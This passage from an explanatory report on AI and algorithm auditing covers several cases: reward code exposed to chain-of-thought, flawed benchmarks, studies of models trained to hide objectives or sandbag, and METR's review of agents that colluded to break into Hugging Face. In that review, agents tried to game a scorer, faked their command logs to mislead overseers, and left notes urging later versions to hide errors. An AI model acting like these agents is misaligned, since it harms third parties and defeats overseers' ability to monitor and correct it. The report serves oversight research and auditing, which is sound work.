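Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Testing missed the problem because nobody ran that test, which would have taken far less work than the journalists' two-year investigation. The city had already paused the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published exact scores, because outside auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results.

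### Twitter's ranking code, before and after

Twitter published much of the code that picks posts for its users' feeds on March 31, 2023. It turned out to be "a standard engagement prediction algorithm", as Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, put it. A trained model predicts the chance that a user will like a post, reply to it, and so on. The code multiplies each chance by a value that Twitter's staff set by hand, then adds up the results:

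score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) + …

These two values come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, in which the programmer ernests examines the code. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a reply that the post's author responded to counted even more. Suppose the model makes the following predictions about two invented posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
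|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 0.5% | about 0.17 |
| Insult to a football team | 4% | 3% | about 0.43 |

The insult ranks higher because somebody decided to value replies so highly. The code revealed that choice, which people could have argued about in 2022 if they had known. But the code doesn't show which posts get a 3% chance of a reply, because the trained model produces that number. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, the release lacked the model's weights, the data and some key parameters. For such reasons, one critic called the release "completely dishonest" in Robison (2023), *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*. That seems too harsh, since the formula was new information, but outsiders couldn't reproduce a single feed with it.

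Even the readable values caused confusion. NYU CSMaP relays a former Facebook data scientist's statement that a reply was worth 27 retweets. A retweet counted twice as much as a like, so by the programmer's figures a reply was worth 27 likes, or only 13.5 retweets. Either Twitter changed the file between the two readings or somebody mixed up likes and retweets. mjtsai, in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*, quotes a third set of values, in which likes get a boost of 30 and replies a boost of 1. These values probably belonged to a different model, which uses less computation and narrows down the candidates before the main ranking. Nobody can interpret a number in a ranking system without knowing which step uses it and whether that step is still in use.

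Readers also found labels in Twitter's code for posts by Republicans, by Democrats and by Elon Musk, who owned the company. According to fosspost's *Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm*, it was unclear whether Twitter used the party labels to promote or demote anyone, or only to keep statistics. The developers then deleted the labels. An auditor who can read only part of a system can often see that it computes a label, but can't rule out that an unpublished part uses it.

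She also couldn't easily have checked by running the system. The company acknowledges in its description of the repository, *the algorithm*, that the top-level files needed to build the whole program are missing.

In January 2026, the company, by then called X, published the code of a rebuilt ranking system. X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules. A model based on the language model Grok now predicts users' actions from their past behavior. The code still adds up weighted predictions, and readers can see which actions count and which posts the filters remove, such as those from blocked accounts. But X left out the values of the weights, so the new release reveals less about the company's priorities than the old one did.

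Even if the new code has no label like the one for Musk's posts, the model may rank his posts highly if they got unusually many replies in the training data. To find out, an auditor would have to run the trained model on the same post under different authors' names.

### Errors in training code

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task and reward code scores the attempt. The model usually writes out its chain of thought first, and some developers try to keep this reasoning from the reward code so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions. METR's questions to Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 uncovered a lapse in which the reasoning had reached the reward code, but the problem recurred afterwards.

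In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its documentation of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the chain of thought. The following year, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of training attempts. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set in science and mathematics. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Even when a company has such a policy, someone has to check that dozens of programs follow it.

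Several such errors have now come to light.

| Model | Share of training attempts affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier and separate error | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as summarised by Webull, a brokerage. Webull adds that new controls should bring the share below 0.1%.

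*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the 8% error was easy to catch. Somebody could have taken 100 random attempts and looked at exactly what the reward code received. The chance that none of the 100 would show the error is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,000. But for the earlier error, which affected under 0.01% of attempts, the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of success. The reviewer would also have to know that the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. The post guesses, and calls it wild speculation, that many groups wrote reward code in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of it.

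The post also suggests an automatic test of whether the reward changes when only the reasoning in an attempt is changed. The hospital's testers do the same when they switch the antibiotic field on and off. OpenAI also used software to find its own error. It scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

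Finding the error did not show whether it had done any harm. One reader of the Alignment Forum post objected that the reasoning should be irrelevant to a task such as filling in a spreadsheet, since the reward depends only on whether the spreadsheet is right. Another replied that a learned grader might well mark down a model that announces a plan to cheat. Reading the code can't settle this, because Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are learned. It could if the reward were a simple comparison of two numbers.

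OpenAI ran experiments to check for harm and found no easily measured difference between rewards from graders with access to the model's reasoning and rewards from graders without it. Its measure of how much a model's reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also retrained a smaller related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got a similar result.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, saw an early draft and broadly agreed that serious harm was unlikely. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the error had caused him. The rest was about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. That would be about 15 attempts in a million, far too few to move an average, yet training on this scale might still teach the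 model to keep quiet. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through a slip.)

A different bug, in the handling of training data, caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag, according to Webull's summary. Anthropic caught and fixed it during training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had made some exercises in which the text already contained a bad action and the model earned its reward by admitting to it. If a training program also treats the bad action as an example to imitate, the model learns to take that action, and a single wrong setting could cause this.

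Anthropic checks its training tasks before using them. It has found and fixed many problems this way, but has not measured how many the check misses. It has tested the software that monitors training as it runs, which detected about 90% of known examples of models exploiting a faulty reward. The software did not reliably detect one exploit, in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. That exploit came from a weakness in what the grader had learned, not from a fault in the code.

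Errors that cause no visible failure can last a long time. The August report also disclosed that a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Errors in evaluation code

Evaluation code can be wrong even when the model and its training are fine. SWE-bench Verified, for years the most quoted test of programming ability, has 500 real problems from open-source software. A model proposes a change to the code, and the evaluation code runs automatic checks on it. If the checks pass, the problem counts as solved.

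In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4%, or about 82 problems, had checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole set, so an honest and perfect programmer could have scored as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. This doesn't correct for the faulty checks, because a model that remembers the official solution will pass them, while a model that works out its own correct solution will not. The test therefore partly rewarded memory near the top of the scale.

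The reviewers used the models' repeated failures to decide which problems to examine, but they had to read each problem and its checks to determine whether the model or the problem was at fault. Because they selected problems that models had failed, the 59.4% is not an estimate for the other 362 problems.

The correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much smaller. It concerned BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A program had checked the transcripts for solutions that the test's designers did not intend, such as coming across the answers. Some weeks after publication, Anthropic ran an improved version of the program. In the best single-agent run, it flagged nine cases that the first version had missed. Anthropic marked them as wrong, and the run's score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

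The score had been wrong for a reason unrelated to the model, and outsiders who saw only the percentage couldn't have known. The 0.7-point change matters only if a rival's score is very close, but Anthropic still listed the correction in a dated changelog at the front of the document. The hospital should expect the same of its vendor's brochure.

### What reading established and what needed a run

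| Case | Established by reading | Needed a run or its records |
|---|---|---|
| FST | The program can drop data | How often it does so, and whom this harms |
| Volkswagen | How the software recognises a test | That the cars pollute more on the road |
| French benefits score | Which inputs raise a score, and by how much | Whether people with high scores really owe more |
| Rotterdam | Which personal details the model uses | Which of them raise a person's score |
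| Twitter, 2023 | That a reply counts far more than a like | Which posts people end up seeing |
| Reasoning exposed to reward code | Which data the reward code receives | How much training was affected, and whether the model changed |
| SWE-bench Verified | That a check rejects correct solutions | Which problems models keep failing |

The French row relies on the published weights because the training code alone would have revealed only the names of the inputs. Nobody has completed the right-hand column for that row.

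These cases don't show that audits usually find something, because people rarely go to court for the code of a program they trust, and newspapers have little reason to report that a welfare formula is adequate. Even in the large sample of engine software, where Contag and colleagues found detection code in 44% of the files they analysed, the cars came from manufacturers already under suspicion.

Audits that never started are also missing from the published record. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the cities the journalists approached, only Rotterdam provided the model file, and they centred their series on it because of that openness, not because its system was especially novel. The cities that refused avoided the bad publicity, whether their models were better or worse than Rotterdam's.

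The hospital therefore can't use these cases to estimate how likely its auditor is to find a serious fault. It could start gathering the data for such an estimate by recording every audit it commissions, including those that find nothing, and sharing the list with other hospitals.

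## What access to weights, training data and logs adds

The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's fraud model needed more than its source code to work out which inputs raised a person's score. The hospital's auditor has so far read only the vendor's code, and the hospital must now decide whether to also ask for the weights, the training data and the vendor's internal records. The vendor will want to know what she could learn from each that she can't learn from the code.

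### From queries to internal records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer). With white-box access, the auditor can see everything inside the model, including the weights, and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and use the system, including source code, training data and internal test results.

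An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. Someone who has only read the source code has some outside-the-box access but can't query the system. Writers also define the terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access and notes that this access typically excludes the training data. A hospital whose contract promises "white-box access" may therefore have no right to the training data, and would do better to list the files it wants in the contract.

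| What the auditor gets | What she can newly find out about the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Queries | The risk it gives to any patient she makes up |
| Weights | How much each field counts |
| Training data | Whose records it learned from, and whether the antibiotic and blood-culture fields always agreed |
| Internal records | How many versions the vendor trained, how each one scored, and why the vendor chose this one |
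| Conversations with staff | What nobody wrote down, such as when doctors at the original hospitals entered their orders |

The weights add very little in this case. The formula has 40 fields and a constant, so there are 41 unknown numbers. Two runs would give the auditor the weight of the antibiotic field, and 41 runs, changing one field at a time, would give her all 41 numbers. If the vendor refuses to hand over the weights but allows unlimited queries with exact risks, she could still work them out in an afternoon. If the program shows only a whole-number score out of 100, her estimates will be rougher.

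She couldn't do this with a large language model, which has billions of weights, so having the weights helps much more there. She can search for failures more efficiently by calculating how a small change to each part of the input would move the output, then changing the input in whichever direction makes a failure more likely. With queries alone, she has to try changes and see what happens. The advantage is clearest for models that process images and smaller for text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive.

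Access to the weights also lets an auditor train a model further to see whether it still has abilities that its developer tried to suppress. A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon even though it could, and further training on a small number of examples can remove the refusals. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was a test of this kind. A developer can also run the training on the auditor's behalf, without releasing the weights.

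In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. She can find examples of pandering by querying the model, but if she finds none, she may have asked the wrong questions. With access to the model's activations, she could train a simple program to guess from them whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't pander to it. This would be better evidence than finding no pandering in a thousand conversations, although a more powerful program might still guess correctly. If the simple program does succeed, she learns only that the model represents users' politics, which any model that processes the conversation is likely to do.

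*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. This doesn't rule out giving them more access. But the paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for a model that can recognise a test, since it could behave differently during one.

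### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a problem that a model was concealing. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

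The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, interpreting the activations and using prompts designed to make the model reveal what it was hiding.

This result supports the case for deeper access, but one unsuccessful team is very little evidence. That team might have failed for other reasons. The other teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also included documents that described the relevant flaws, so a well-chosen search could find them. A real developer's data may not describe a problem so openly.

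Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise with models that deliberately did badly on tests. Again, auditors who could only query the models were unable to identify which ones were underperforming.

### When looking inside helps

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them run the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another wrote programs that passed the given test cases without solving the problem.

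The researchers instilled the behaviours by training some models on example conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The tougher method explicitly penalised confessions.

The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating. In most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

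| Extra tool | Needs the model's internals? | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction that researchers associate with honest answers.

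The best tools were therefore all black-box. But they allow more than an ordinary chat window does, so an auditor with only "query access" should ask whether she can use them.

Tools that exposed the models' internals helped with the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On average, these tools raised the success rate for that group from 40.2% to 46.9%. For example, with models in this group that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. The features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator knew what to ask about. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it found the behaviour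 in 14 of 16 runs. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools that had a helper.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. User sampling helped the investigator discover this, but none of the internal tools did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how it treated people from different companies.

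On models given the tougher training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average with the internal tools than by chatting alone. More information can make an investigator less successful if it is misleading. Under honesty steering, models often falsely reported faults, and the investigator wasted time looking into them. It also overlooked useful evidence. In the model that cheated on test cases, the sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

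The most worrying result is that no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points when used on the models that had learned from example conversations and had the tougher training. If a dangerous model concealed its behaviour as well as these did, none of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues tried would help an investigator like theirs much.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a skilled person or a stronger AI model might use the same tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because they trained each behaviour in deliberately and narrowly. The investigator had no access to the training data, so the results don't contradict the benefit of deeper access that Marks and colleagues reported.

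### What readers of the training data can miss

Some problems are visible in the training data itself. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets. In the sepsis vendor's data, the auditor could count how often doctors ordered antibiotics and a blood culture together. If they always ordered them together, she would ask the testers to look at patients who had only one.

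But data can also affect a model in ways that no one reading the data would notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this by training one language model on data generated by another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, and it sometimes develops a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and a small open model, and another group found it in a Google model.

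The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of extra ones. If that is right, the effect may not occur in other kinds of training. Auditors still can't ignore the effect, because LoRA is common. Sheshadri and colleagues used it for all their models.

An auditor who has only the numbers can't discover the instruction about cats, because it isn't in the dataset. She would have to find it in the developer's records of how the dataset was made. When a model wrote the data, she therefore needs to know which model it was and what instructions it had.

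### Reading the logs of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders couldn't investigate by querying the system mainly responsible, because it was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so the logs were the best evidence left.

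METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from logs. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

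The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages in a system OpenAI used to supply them with software. About 1,200 agents left messages there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

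METR concluded from the logs that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports had said they wanted to steal the solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check. The agents' false belief explains much of what they did, and nobody could have learned about it from the damage at Hugging Face.

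The investigators also had to check whether they had all the relevant logs. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages. It estimates that it ended up with transcripts of a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

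The check worked because there were two records of the same events. The hospital could do a similar check by taking a random sample from its own copy of the nurses' alerts and looking for each one in the vendor's log.

### Who reads a thousand transcripts?

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, the whole set would contain about two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read it all.

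METR therefore relied on AI agents to read most of it, using about $400,000 worth of computation that OpenAI provided free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR didn't have time to read all their findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and METR didn't notice the omission for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

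The agents writing summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project on Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second agent to review the episode, that agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too bad, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board.

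METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed if the model had lied. Using another company's model to judge the attack would at least have kept a participant from judging it, though other models can make careless mistakes too.

The logs weren't completely reliable either. An agent sends commands to a computer, and the transcript records each command and the reply. Some agents learned to replace the program that handled their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded reply was "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such tampering in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests with visible setup steps, but METR can't rule out subtler cases. Its first search for deception missed the tampering, and it found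 most of the cases only after searching specifically for tampering.

Investigators also can't answer every question from logs. METR had described in July the access a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
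| Complete transcripts | Most of the activity between July 7 and July 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the investigation |
| To retrain models without parts of the data, ideally | Not part of the investigation |

METR could have used the prototype to change the instructions or remove the impossible tasks and see whether the agents still attacked. It could have searched the training data for earlier cases in which OpenAI had accidentally rewarded similar cheating. METR had neither, so it could describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not how they came to behave this way or whether they would have done something worse.

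### The order in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets an order in which outsiders can demand access. Under Annex VII, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems begin with the developer's documentation and can also examine the training and test data, remotely if appropriate. They can ask for further tests, or run their own if the developer's tests don't satisfy them. They get access to the trained model and its parameters only if they have tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and they must justify the request.

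Article 74(13) has a similar rule for the national authorities that oversee systems on the market. They can demand source code if they need it to judge whether a high-risk system complies with the law, and if checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as large language models. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate one to investigate risks on a European scale, or if the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

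An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type, so no one will know for a while how strictly certifiers and developers interpret "insufficient".

This order of access makes some sense because documents and data can expose leakage at little risk to the developer, and Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that well-designed queries can often find more than today's tools for reading activations. It also gives auditors data that developers often withhold even from those who see the weights.

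The weakness is that the auditor has to show that her other checks were insufficient, and all of them can miss a hidden flaw. If the sepsis model relies too heavily on blood cultures, for instance, tests on the old records may not reveal it, and she would have no failure to point to. A better rule would let her justify access by the kind of system and the harm it could do. For example, she could say that queries alone have failed to identify models that deliberately do badly on tests, and that she needs the weights to rule out this behavior.

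### Secrets and how to protect them

Developers have good reasons to be careful with weights and training data. Someone who steals the weights of a large model can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a small company's weights may be most of what it has to sell. Training data can contain private information, and the sepsis vendor probably has no right to pass on other hospitals' patient records.

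Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking it away. The developer can keep the weights on its servers and let auditors run their own analyses through an interface. Some intermediate results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the interface needs careful design, and Casper and colleagues want someone to settle disputes over particular requests. Auditors can instead work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules add protection, as they do in financial auditing.

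They also argue that a company's employees may be more likely than its auditors to pass on know-how, because competitors regularly try to hire them. This is plausible for know-how but less reassuring about the weights, because every additional person with access is another target for a thief, however honest that person is. The risk is worth taking when the auditor has a question she can't answer more safely, which is a reason to make her state the question first.

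Patient records need a different arrangement. Casper and colleagues describe one in which the developer gives auditors a mock version of the model and data, the auditors use it to write their analysis, and the developer runs that analysis on the real model and data. The hospital's auditor could write a short program that counts how often antibiotic orders and blood cultures occurred together, and receive only the totals. She would want to watch the vendor run the program, or have the vendor deposit a hash of the data beforehand, since otherwise she couldn't be sure which records the vendor used.

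The hospital should therefore ask for unlimited queries that return exact risks, totals from the training data, a list of every version the vendor trained, along with each version's test scores, and an hour with the engineer who chose between them. The vendor does not need to share its weights file, because the auditor can work out what is in it.

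## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: what they may see, publish and stop

The vendor may agree to all this because it wants the hospital's money. An AI company training a large model has no such buyer waiting, so outside evaluators depend on its goodwill or on the law for access.

In 2026, some AI companies began to take in outside evaluators as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. Such an arrangement can let evaluators see what the company's own staff see, publish what they find, and stop the company from taking the next step, but they may have one of these powers without the others. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests, for example, it saw OpenAI's early draft but could neither publish what had changed nor delay the release.

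### Testing before training ends

Outside evaluators often used to test only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, considers this too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which testing the model doesn't reveal. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

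The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for the first reason, because nobody would have run a pre-release test on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more detailed argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A finished model can hide scheming only if nobody sees it misbehave while its developers have effective oversight, and if its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. Apollo worries that a model could show clear signs of scheming in the middle of training and lose them by the end.

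Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 samples of a model's reasoning at each of five points in training, and counts the samples in which the model plans to mislead its grader. (These numbers are invented.)

| Training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with such a plan | 0 | 12 | 90 | 8 | 0 |

An evaluator who receives only the finished model sees only the final count, which is zero. The model may have lost the habit, or it may have learned not to write its plans down. The earlier counts don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that something important happened between the 60% and 80% stages. An evaluator who has those counts can ask what the company changed in that period.

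Apollo proposes three ways to investigate. Evaluators can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They can inspect the training data, including the tasks and rewards. They can also review the company's decisions, using a record of what staff noticed during training and how they responded.

The need for the last of these is the least obvious. If staff find a troubling plan in the model's reasoning, adding some training examples with better reasoning may be a sensible repair. But if they do this every time, the effect could become hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its plans. An auditor who checked only whether the reward code could read the reasoning, which was the error in Claude Mythos Preview's training, would find nothing wrong.

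Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and that nobody has yet seen scheming emerge outside experiments. It also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in companies allowing them. But some worrying behaviour has appeared during training. GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to OpenAI findings described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

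Companies have reason to hesitate to give outside evaluators access, because a training run contains their most valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes between two kinds of secret. Training data is valuable mostly in bulk, so a company can keep it on its own computers and limit how much leaves. An idea about a model's architecture may fit in one sentence, which an evaluator can remember whatever the network controls, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

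A company could start with an old training run, whose secrets matter less, or share only the data used between two checkpoints that behave differently. In the invented example, that would be the data used between the 60% and 80% checkpoints.

### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

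METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing what it covers.

These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to companies' internal models and private information, but needed their approval to disclose anything non-public. In the week of the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

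METR is the only evaluator Anthropic has named in the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Does it need approval to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Yes |
| Second | More information | No, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Similar to the second tier |

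SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards, but until then it can block what SecureBio writes. Readers need to know an outside evaluator's tier to judge its approval of a chapter.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, which looks like a clear breach of the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

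Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that this comparison works against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That is plausible, since METR had to rely on AI agents to read the logs of a single incident at OpenAI.

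The comparison also fails because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only write about Anthropic, and more staff wouldn't fix that.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. It said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

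METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also plan to assess OpenAI's monitoring again, after a pilot review that summer. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developers.

Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but says it looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair. An organisation whose findings are mainly for the developer's own researchers is doing something different from independent evaluation, even if it also publishes what it learns.

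According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

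Transluce controls its report, but it can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That last category is very broad. Evaluators are embedded to see non-public information, so it covers nearly everything they learn. Anthropic's redaction categories for METR are much narrower, so it would be easier to notice if Anthropic went beyond them.

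One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement over Anthropic's top tier is that no single organisation's blind spots affect all of the work. But the four organisations have different tasks, so they won't do much to check one another's results.

### Apollo's four claims

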